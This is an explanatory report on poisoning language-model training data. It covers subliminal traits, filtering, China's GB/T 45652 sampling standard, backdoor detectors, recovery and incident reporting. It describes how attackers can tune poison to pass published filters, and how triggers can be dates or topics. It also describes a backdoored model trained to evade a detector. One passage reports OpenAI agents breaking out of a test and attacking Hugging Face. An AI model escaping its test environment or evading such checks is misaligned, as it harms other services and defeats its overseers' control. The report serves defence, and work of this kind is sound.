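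The results varied by model and animal. On one model, training on the 30% of examples with the highest scores reproduced the whole preference for dogs, while training on only the lowest-scoring examples made the preference weaker than it had been before training. The same method separated the data for elephants much less well. On the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, scores for whole examples were no better than chance for any animal except dogs. Scoring individual tokens worked better, probably because a few tokens scattered over many examples carry most of the signal. The team could not explain why a method worked in one case and failed in another.

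Even a reliable version would be of limited use, because the developer must already have trained a model on the suspect data and must specify which behaviour to trace. The method suits an investigation after somebody has noticed a fault.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to do without the specification. They fine-tuned copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compared the changes in the weights. Skills such as coding should appear strongly in some sets of changes and weakly in others, whereas a trait of the teacher should appear about equally in all. Their estimate of the trait is therefore the average change, scaled down wherever the datasets disagree:

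û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change and S measures the spread between datasets. Exaggerating û made the model mention its hidden preference in unrelated answers, which let the researchers identify the trait. Subtracting û suppressed the trait with almost no loss of skill. The method produces a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. The team has tested it only on animal preferences in a seven-billion-parameter model. The method repairs the model but does not remove the poisoned data.

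### Human review and a million false alarms

People can notice problems that no filter was built to find. Koh and colleagues concede that some of their poisoned examples might have looked odd to an expert. But a training dataset can contain too many documents for people to review.

Suppose a dataset has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about one million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about eight working years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 4.4 million clean documents.

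The developer could delete everything the detector flags. That would remove 0.1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in the 250-document experiment. Nobody would have to read the false alarms, although they may fall mostly on unusual dialects or specialist subjects. But the developer would not learn whether an attack had taken place, because a clean dataset would also produce about a million flags, give or take a thousand by chance, and another 225 would not stand out. The developer therefore could not trace the source of an attack or warn anyone about it.

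A second detector could reduce the number of documents people need to review. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes on different documents, it would leave about 200 poisoned documents among 1,000 clean ones, which one person could read in 20 hours. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same unusual documents, so more would remain. The 90% figure is also optimistic, because it would normally come from tests on known poison.

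A fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 short examples would take one person about 170 hours to read. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless but did not test whether other reviewers would agree. Still, it's hard to see what a reviewer could object to in a correct and very short answer. Reading a random sample, as China's national standard requires, takes less time but is better suited to finding problems that are common in the data.

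### Would a common cleansing standard help?

The experiments support a common minimum standard for filtering. In the tests above, basic filters completely stopped the crude attacks, which are the ones most people could mount. A developer that skips these filters also puts at risk anyone who builds on its datasets and models.

Shared blocklists would help too, especially for small developers. If one team found 30 compromised sites, as in the brake-fluid example, other teams could drop the affected pages without repeating the investigation. An attacker could check the list and move to a new domain, so the list would need constant updating. Someone could also plant poison on a competitor's site to get it listed. The list's operators would have to check reports and remove sites once their owners had cleaned them.

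The objection to a uniform method is that attackers can study it. In the 2018 experiments, only the attacks designed around the detectors succeeded. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data. Defenders lose much of that advantage if they publish a filter and never change it. The attacker can run drafts through the filter, much as Graf and colleagues ran test comments through Olmo 3's public filters, and publish only the text that passes.

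Developers who use the same filter are also vulnerable to the same documents. Suppose five developers each have a filter that misses 10% of an attacker's documents. If the attacker publishes 1,000 documents without testing them, about 100 get into each dataset, whether the filters are the same or different. If all five developers use one published filter, the attacker can prepare 1,000 documents that pass it, and all 1,000 get into every dataset. If the filters differ and only one is public, all 1,000 get into the dataset that uses the public filter, but only about 100 get into each of the others. The real difference would be smaller, because developers train their filters on similar examples.

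Keeping all filters secret would be worse, because outsiders could not test them as they tested Olmo 3's, which the Allen Institute had published. A standard could instead specify the cleansing steps and the required result, and let each developer add unpublished detectors. An auditor could test the result by planting known poison in a copy of the raw data and counting how much survives filtering. The auditor would need new poison each time, or developers would tune their filters to the test.

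Such a test would do little against subliminal data, which the best-informed filters missed. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A standard could require both and limit the share of fine-tuning data that comes from a single model.

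## Inspecting a dataset by sample: China's national standard worked through

China already has a national procedure for inspecting training data, with fixed sample sizes and pass marks. It appears in *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652-2025), a 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public. Its drafters included the national computer emergency centre, several universities, and companies that train models themselves, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

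### The pass marks

A developer first assesses each source and must not use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer checks a sample again and applies the same limit. The developer must record the web address of anything taken from a website, and the dataset name, supplier and contract or licence for anything obtained from another organisation. For data from users, it needs a record of their permission.

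Each type of data must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. Images are one type, and so is all text in a single language. The developer then filters all the data using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual spot checks. "Prohibited content" below means the illegal or harmful material the standard is meant to exclude. An inspector tests the results as follows.

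| Subject of the check | What the inspector examines | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of sources | At least 10% of the developer's source assessments | No source above the 5% limit went into training |
| Record of origins | At least 1,000 items for each type of source | Every item carries its origin |
| Filtering | At least 1,000 filtered items | No prohibited content went into training |
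| Finished data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | 96% free of prohibited content |
| Finished data, by machine | At least 10% of all items | 98% free of prohibited content |
| Detection of poison | System logs | Optional |

Even a small company could afford to have someone read 4,000 items.

### What a sample of 4,000 can find

The 96% pass mark allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. This is a good test for common problems. If 3% of a dataset were prohibited content, the sample would contain about 120 bad items and the dataset would almost always pass. At 5%, the sample would contain about 200, and the dataset would pass only about once in 500 attempts. These odds are nearly the same for a million documents or a trillion, because the precision of an estimated percentage depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size.

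Finding a few particular documents is a different problem. Suppose a dataset has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier. Each document the inspector draws has a one in four million chance of being poisoned. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/4,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

So 999 inspections in 1,000 would not include a single poisoned document. A 95% chance of drawing one requires a sample of about 12 million documents, the value of n that solves (1 − 1/4,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05. One person reading a document a minute would need about 100 working years to read them all. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which may be ordinary prose.

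The standard applies the same 4,000-item check to fine-tuning data, where the check is much more likely to find poisoned examples. The table assumes 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset and 50 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset, the low end of the range that worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Dataset | Poisoned items | Expected number in the sample | Chance of drawing at least one |
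| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 50 | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 50 | 2 | 87% |
| 1 million fine-tuning examples | 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 billion pretraining documents | 250 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents | 250 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

A sample from a small fine-tuning dataset will therefore almost certainly contain poisoned examples, and the difficulty is recognising them. Even if the inspector recognised all 20 in the top row and counted each as a failure, the total would be far below the limit of 160 and the dataset would pass. A percentage limit allows individual failures, but an inspector looking for poison has to investigate even one confirmed example.

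The machine check covers far more documents. It samples a tenth of the one billion, which would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But its keywords and classifiers screen for prohibited content, and the dataset can pass even if up to two million of the sampled documents fail. GB/T 45652 also doesn't require the inspector to use different tools from those the developer used for filtering. If the tools are the same, a document that got past the filter will get past the inspection too.

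An inspector could improve the odds by choosing where to look. Suppose one million of the billion documents come from domains that first appeared in the past year, and all 250 poisoned documents are among them. A random sample of 4,000 from that million would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The standard calls for a random sample of all the training data, so this would have to be an extra check. Inspectors could draw the sample using the web addresses that the standard requires developers to keep, though the check would miss an attacker who used older sites.

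### Why a dataset can pass without a search for poison

Clause 4(n) of GB/T 45652 recommends that developers test pretraining and fine-tuning data for poison and repair or filter out what they find. This is not a requirement, because the clause uses "should" (宜) rather than "shall" (应). It gives two examples of poison: large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data meant to lower a model's overall performance, and data with particular features meant to produce wrong answers in particular cases. The second example is broad enough to include backdoors.

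The evaluation rules in clause 7.1(c) list the result of this test as optional. A dataset can therefore conform to the standard even if nobody checked it for poison, but it fails if the hand-checked sample contains 161 prohibited items. The check is light even when a developer opts for the poison test, because the inspector looks through system logs for signs that the developer identified and treated poisoned data. The standard sets no detection rate and doesn't require planting known poison to measure one.

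Making poison detection optional was probably sensible, because detectors perform poorly against attacks designed to evade them. A requirement to "detect poison" would be easy to satisfy with a weak detector, and an inspector would have no way to tell it from a good one. Still, the standard could have required a basic search, since basic filters stop crude attacks.

The clause on poisoning is newer than the rest of the procedure. China published a draft of the standard in April 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). The draft lists data poisoning among the risks but includes no instruction to look for it. It already had the 4,000-item sample and the 96% and 98% pass marks. The final version added the recommendation on poisoning and raised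 the sample for checking records of origin from 100 items to 1,000.

Two mandatory requirements address poisoning more directly. The first is that developers assess the "authenticity" of their training data, but the standard doesn't define the word or set a threshold, and the inspector only checks whether an assessment took place. The second, for fine-tuning data in specialised fields, is more precise. A developer building a medical model, for example, must have a mechanism for finding wrong statements, hidden misleading claims and invented or altered content, and must record what it did about them. The inspector samples those records. This covers some targeted poisoning if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice errors such as a wrong dose.

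### The rules on sources

The record-keeping rules probably protect against poisoning more than the sampling does, because they preserve the addresses needed to trace a bad page. The standard also requires developers to separate and label training batches so that they can trace data to a particular batch. For text written by another model, developers must record the provider, the version and the time they obtained the text. This would fill the gap in version records that Longpre and colleagues found in public datasets.

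Inspecting these records by sample works well because gaps, when they occur, tend to affect many records. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of exposing a gap that affects 0.3% of the data. However, GB/T 45652 doesn't call for a hash of each document, so an inspector can confirm that a page has a recorded address but not that its text matches what the crawler saved.

The two-source rule is less useful. It sets a minimum for each source but no maximum, so a developer could take 99% of its English text from one supplier and 1% from another. A cap on the largest source would do more against attacks whose success depends on the share of data poisoned. Neither rule would do much against backdoors that need only a few hundred documents, and each added source gives attackers another place to insert them.

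It is also unclear how the rule applies to web crawls. A related standard, GB/T 45654, defines a data source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like". If every source must supply at least 1% of a data type, there can be at most 100 sources of English text, yet a single Common Crawl archive covers millions of domains. Developers presumably count the whole archive as one source, so the 5% limit applies to the archive as a whole and one thoroughly bad site in it would not change the result. Applying the limit to each domain would be more useful, but a site with a few planted comments would still pass.

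### What "safety" includes

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and in these standards it also covers political censorship. GB/T 45652 takes its definition of illegal or harmful content from an appendix to GB/T 45654, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) gives in English. The relevant part lists 29 risks under four headings.

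Eight of the standard's risks concern violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy. The appendix on assessment methods calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the first eight risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum for the commercial or individual-rights risks.

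Poisoning isn't among the 29 risks, so an inspector can count a poisoned document as a failure only if its text fits one of them. Gibberish after a trigger word fits none of them. A false drug dose could count as endangering someone's health, if the inspector knew it was false. The appendix does list "inaccurate content", but under a fifth heading for services such as medical information and finance, and the 5% limit on sources doesn't cover that heading.

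The political categories could help some poisoners. These filters would probably flag planted false stories that favour the Chinese government less often than accurate reporting that criticises it. Removing the critical reporting could also leave a data void for planted stories to fill, though nobody seems to have tested how much this matters.

The procedure doesn't depend on the list of 29 risks. Another country could keep the sample sizes, source records and pass marks, and substitute its own risks. The result would be a reasonable test of quality, with the same weakness against rare poison.

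### Two companion standards

SAMR issued GB/T 45652 on 25 April 2025 together with two related standards. GB/T 45654, the general one, covers training data, models and the services built on them. For training data it repeats the 5% source limit and the 96% and 98% pass marks, but requires at least 4,000 hand-checked items for each kind of data, such as text or images, rather than 4,000 from the whole collection.

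It also requires providers to regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. This inspection is a mandatory part of the assessment, unlike the search for poisoned data, so a developer that skips the data search still has to look for backdoors, one possible effect of poisoning. Here too, the assessor reviews the developer's technical plans and records, so a developer could pass by running a method that finds nothing.

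The third standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), covers data annotation, which includes writing sample answers and ranking replies. Its number is GB/T 45674, and it names data poisoning as one of the main security problems in this work. Its rules suit that threat better than random sampling does:

- The person who labels an item and the person who reviews it must be different, and people who leave the project must lose their access to the data.
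- At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety data, meaning examples that teach a model to answer dangerous questions safely. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the safety check, the organiser must discard the batch.
- Every correction must have a record of the original annotator, the person who changed it, both versions and both times.

The records would let an organiser trace a dishonest annotator's work, and the review rule stops a lone annotator from adding safety data that nobody else has read. But other fine-tuning data needs only a manual spot check of each batch, with no minimum sample size, so an attacker would do better to hide a backdoor among ordinary questions and answers, where nobody might read it. Two annotators colluding, one writing and one reviewing, could also get past the rule for safety data, although the standard provides for a supervisor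 who samples both people's work.

### Who checks, and whether the standards bind

GB/T 45652 describes self-assessment by the developer and assessment by an outside organisation, but doesn't require the outside assessment. In a self-assessment, the developer draws the sample, decides which items fail and reports the result. The draft said that regulators might also use the standard as a reference, but the final version's statement of scope omits this.

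The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a standards seller's catalogue entry, lists GB/T 45674 as a recommended national standard, and the other two have the same prefix. "Shall" in these documents therefore sets out what a developer must do to claim conformity, but doesn't by itself oblige anyone to claim it.

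In practice the standards may have more force than this suggests. The introduction to GB/T 45654 says that it supports the filing and registration of generative AI services, particularly those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and can be used with the other two standards. A company that needs to file its service has a strong reason to follow whatever document the officials use. It has less reason to follow GB/T 45652, because it can meet the data requirements in the general standard without reading the specialised one.

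There is little public evidence about what companies do in practice. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures in GB/T 45654 are, given how competitive and fast-moving China's AI industry is. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) adds that China's standards body had begun to delay publishing full texts, often for months. In November 2025, after GB/T 45652 had taken effect, CSET still hadn't found a public copy of the final version. Companies that helped draft the standard would have known its contents, but a small developer or an outside researcher could have had trouble learning the rules.

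### A binding duty for companion chatbots

One set of Chinese rules makes preventing data poisoning a legal duty. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that five government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools fall outside them unless they involve such interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the measures by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

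Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) reproduces the draft of December 2025, which required providers to clean and label their training data, make it more transparent and reliable, and prevent data poisoning and tampering. The final measures keep this requirement in Article 11(2) and add that providers must do the cleaning and labelling "in accordance with relevant national provisions". They also keep the duties to assess the safety of machine-written training data and to inspect training data routinely. The draft required the sources of training data to be lawful and traceable, but the final article requires only that they be lawful.

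Unlike the standards, these measures have an enforcement procedure. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again in certain cases, such as when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover the handling of training data. The provider sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the reports every year and can inspect the company on site. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces suspension of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) if people's lives or health are harmed. The draft had no fines. For a large company, the suspension would matter far more than the fine.

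The measures don't specify how a provider should prevent poisoning or how much poisoned data is acceptable. A provider can meet all the mandatory requirements of GB/T 45652, the obvious standard to consult for a method, without testing for poison. A provincial office checking whether a provider had met its legal duty would have to ask for more than a certificate of conformity. It could start with the detection logs, which are optional under the standard.

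## Finding poison after training, recovering and warning others

A dataset can pass every check described so far and still contain enough poison to plant a backdoor, so a developer also has to test the finished model. The tester doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possibility. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years.

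Many triggers aren't fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes triggers that work only when a prompt contains several separate parts, and others that are a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which the trigger was the current year in the model's background instructions. A tester who never changed the date would see only good behaviour.

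### Testing a model without knowing the trigger

A customer who can only send prompts to a model can run only the weakest tests for poisoning. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts and watching for a sudden change in behaviour.

Someone who has the model's weights can do more. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples. Prompting a model with the markers that normally structure a chat can make it reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner cuts the leaked text into candidate phrases and ranks them by their effects on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.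 Partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

This depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they built. They instead compare the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's, then run both on a wide range of test prompts. The ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of their backdoors was triggered when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were only about Harry Potter stood out, as did prompts expressing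 obsession with a fictional franchise, which would give an auditor a strong hint about the trigger.

Two other tests suit models adapted from an existing one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) covers add-on files for image generators and searches the whole vocabulary for tokens that act as triggers.

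| Test | What the tester needs | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Prompts only | Triggered in 2.16% of rounds; none on one of six models | 0.17% of rounds |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean reference model | Related prompts ranked above chance in 8 of 8 models | No rate for whole models in the main results |
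| *Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights and clean fine-tuned models | Every backdoored model among 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction |
| *TokenScanner* | Add-on file and image model | 96.55% | 10.95% |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which also reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of clearing all 13.

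The fine-tuning test initially flagged two of its six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both errors, but the threshold for one family of models is still based on a single clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues' method produces a shortlist of prompts for a person to investigate. About 26 of their 518 groups of prompts would fall in the top 5% on any model, clean or not. The researchers had also placed a few groups close to the triggers. They don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters.

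As with the data filters, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. If a hosting site ran TokenScanner on 10,000 image add-ons, 100 of them backdoored, it would flag about 97 of the backdoored add-ons and 1,084 clean ones. The looping test has a low false-alarm rate per round, but the risk adds up. A tester who ran 200 rounds on a clean model would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm.

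All five tests used backdoors that came from fine-tuning, so they offer little evidence about backdoors caused by a few hundred poisoned pages in pretraining data. Comparing models is also harder in that case, because two models trained on the same poisoned crawl could share a backdoor that the comparison would miss. Since so many developers rely on Common Crawl, a good reference model trained on different web text may be hard to find.

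A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites small classifiers that read the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models and predicted, almost without error, when they were about to misbehave. Some had no information about the trigger. A developer could run one while customers use the model, although this would give no warning before release. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect recognition of known triggers inside models of one and eight billion parameters. However, the internal features that recognised a trigger did not always control the response, so switching them off could leave the backdoor working.

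### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a scanner then finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to 1.3%. If it catches only 30% of the kind of backdoor this attacker used, the chance falls only to 7.2%. Nobody knows which figure applies, because researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they have built or collected themselves.

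An attacker can also try to evade the test. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to evade their detector, its backdoor activated at most 48% of the time when it should have, compared with 100% before. This is encouraging, although they tried it on only one backdoor. This kind of evasion is also more relevant to someone who publishes a tampered model than to a data poisoner, who doesn't control the training. The researchers still warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

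### Tracing and removing the poison

Once a scan or customer complaint reveals a trigger, the developer can search the training data for it. The developer can then use provenance records to find other data from the same sites, supplier or annotator, and batch identifiers like those China's standard requires to find which training runs used that data.

If no trigger is known, the developer can work backwards from the bad behaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can estimate from as little as one wrong answer which training items caused it. Retraining the model without those items undid several kinds of poisoning. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports a method that ranked poisoned examples well above harmless ones without any information about the trigger or the behaviour, scoring 0.946 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method used the model from before and after the poisoning,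 along with clean and poisoned data, and a developer investigating a real attack might not have all of these. The uneven results on subliminal data described earlier are another reason to treat such rankings as leads to check.

The developer should then remove more than the items it has identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that even retraining from scratch worked poorly when the researchers removed 80% of the poison or less. This was true even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Suppose an attacker got 1,000 documents into a pretraining dataset and the developer found 800. The remaining 200 might still be enough to plant a backdoor, since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded in the 250-document experiment. Deleting every page from the affected sites is safer and usually removes little of the dataset. In the brake-fluid example, it would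 have removed 4,000 pages out of 10 million.

### Retraining, rolling back or correcting the model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the poison was in fine-tuning data, a developer can go back to the checkpoint from before that stage, remove the bad data and repeat only the training that followed.

Going back to a checkpoint from before the poison doesn't work so well for pretraining. Developers usually shuffle the data, so if it contains 250 poisoned documents, the first will on average appear only 0.4% of the way through. They would therefore have to repeat almost all of the training, which for a model like Olmo 3 means nearly 5.93 trillion tokens, as well as all the later stages.

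Corrective fine-tuning takes far less compute than retraining. If each example were 500 tokens long, the 2,000 examples that nearly removed Pythia's backdoor in the 250-document study would total a million tokens, about one six-millionth of the tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports that, in a small experiment with wrongly labelled data, corrections took about ten seconds and retraining took more than 15 minutes. The corrections restored most of the model's accuracy, but no method fully removed the effect of the wrong labels.

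Methods built to delete personal data from a model are less promising. *Potion* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark in which two leading methods of this kind failed to remove poison, while a third had limited success and badly damaged the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, but Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial training taught a model to hide its trigger better.

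A developer who knows which behaviour to correct may still miss a second backdoor planted by the same attacker. Retraining without the attacker's sources would remove both, whereas corrective examples would target only the known one. For a minor fault, a reasonable compromise is to correct the model now and exclude the sources from the next pretraining run. If the hidden behaviour could cause serious harm, such as installing an attacker's program, the developer should withdraw the model until it has been retrained.

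The developer should test the repaired model with the original trigger and with shortened and misspelled versions of it, and scan the model again. It should also run the same tests on a stored copy of the poisoned model. If a scan doesn't flag the poisoned copy, a clean result for the repaired model isn't evidence that the repair worked.

### Five developers and one poisoned dataset

Suppose five developers train on the same poisoned public dataset, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing the poison. The chance that at least one notices is 67%, so a reliable warning system would raise each developer's chance of learning about the poison from 20% to 67%, even if nobody's detection methods improved.

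Who can act on the warning depends on what it contains. Two of the other four developers might have exact copies of the pages. A third might have stripped out menus and changed the spacing, and the fourth might have received the pages through another dataset that discarded the page addresses.

| Information shared | Who can use it | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset name and version | Anyone who recorded the datasets used | Doesn't identify the pages |
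| Hashes of the pages | The two with exact copies | A single changed space prevents a match |
| Addresses and fetch times | Anyone with page-level records | May cast suspicion on site owners who are victims |
| Distinctive phrases | All four, by searching their text | Attackers can rewrite their next batch |
| Trigger and resulting behaviour | All four, by testing their models | Others could activate backdoors in models still in use |

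The developer could send the trigger privately to known users of the dataset and publish it once they have had time to repair their models, as security researchers often do with software flaws. For the format of these warnings, MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the main public list of software vulnerabilities, proposes adapting STIX 2.1, an existing standard for exchanging information about cyberattacks, in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). The paper's list of useful details includes the affected AI files, the affected system and its users, the attacker and how the victim detected the incident.

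### Where a warning can go

The obvious first contact is the dataset's publisher or host. Either can stop new downloads, as LAION did in 2023, but neither can delete copies that developers already have. A host that requires logins could write to everyone who had downloaded the files. If downloads were anonymous, it could only post a notice, which some of those people might miss.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for poisoning training data. One of its case studies is the VirusTotal incident. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS material, researchers at the security company McAfee uncovered it after noticing an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Trend Micro, also a security company, has submitted a case of real data poisoning against a cloud-hosted model. Such entries help defenders understand attacks, but they don't alert the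 users of a particular dataset.

ATLAS also has an incident-sharing service that comes closer to this. Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE, and a group of trusted contributors receives protected, anonymised reports. To help the five developers, those reports would have to keep the dataset's name and the page hashes. Any developer outside the trusted group might still not learn of the incident.

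Companies can also share information about AI incidents voluntarily with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency's playbook for sharing this information sets out what it will do with a report (CISA, 2025). Companies can use CISA's encrypted web form as well.

America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, like those that already exist for industries such as health care. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was under government review and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him as describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". No launch has become public since. An unrelated private body, also called AI-ISAC (2025), began operating in October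 2025, which could confuse developers looking for the official one. IT-ISAC, the information-technology industry's centre, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing network instead of creating a new centre.

In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it checks reports of software vulnerabilities found by AI, removes duplicates and speeds up repairs. This process doesn't easily fit poisoned datasets, because no software vendor can patch the models already trained on them.

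Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in the same month. The industry group plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Its more than 100 member companies include Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets concerned. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members. If any of the five developers were among those four non-members, the alliance's warning might not reach them.

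### Duties to report

A duty to report would make warnings less dependent on goodwill, but most existing duties apply only after harm or a cyberattack. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer who found a backdoor before anyone had used it would normally have nothing to report under that definition.

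In the United States, CISA has been preparing a cyber-incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure. A report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) urges the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which might bring AI developers under the rule. CISA would still have to decide whether harmful text on a public web page counts as a cyber incident when nobody broke into the developer's systems.

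CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that, at a meeting on 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The standards could cover poisoned data if their drafters chose to include it. However, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA, which already receives voluntary reports, has been missing from public discussions of the task force.

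### Why firms stay silent

Companies have recent evidence that disclosure brings legal trouble. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). CNA reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts only weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. None of these cases involved poisoned data, but a company's lawyers would probably see the same risk in admitting that a product had a backdoor.

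Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. A 2015 US law protects companies that exchange information about digital threats. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Congress extended the law briefly, to January 2026, and the House then proposed extending it to September. In November, CNA reported that it was due to expire in December. A separate government council once gave participants liability protection for candid discussions, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that its replacement does not.

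Competition law is another worry. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. This may make cooperation easier, but the accord doesn't formally exempt them from competition law. Sharing hashes of poisoned pages should be much easier to defend than an agreement about the pace of development, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells.

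A warning about a dataset also requires less disclosure than a report of a breach, because the developer can describe the poisoned pages without revealing which of its products, if any, used them. The warning still reveals that the developer had a copy, which may expose it to copyright claims, so an intermediary that removes the sender's name would help.

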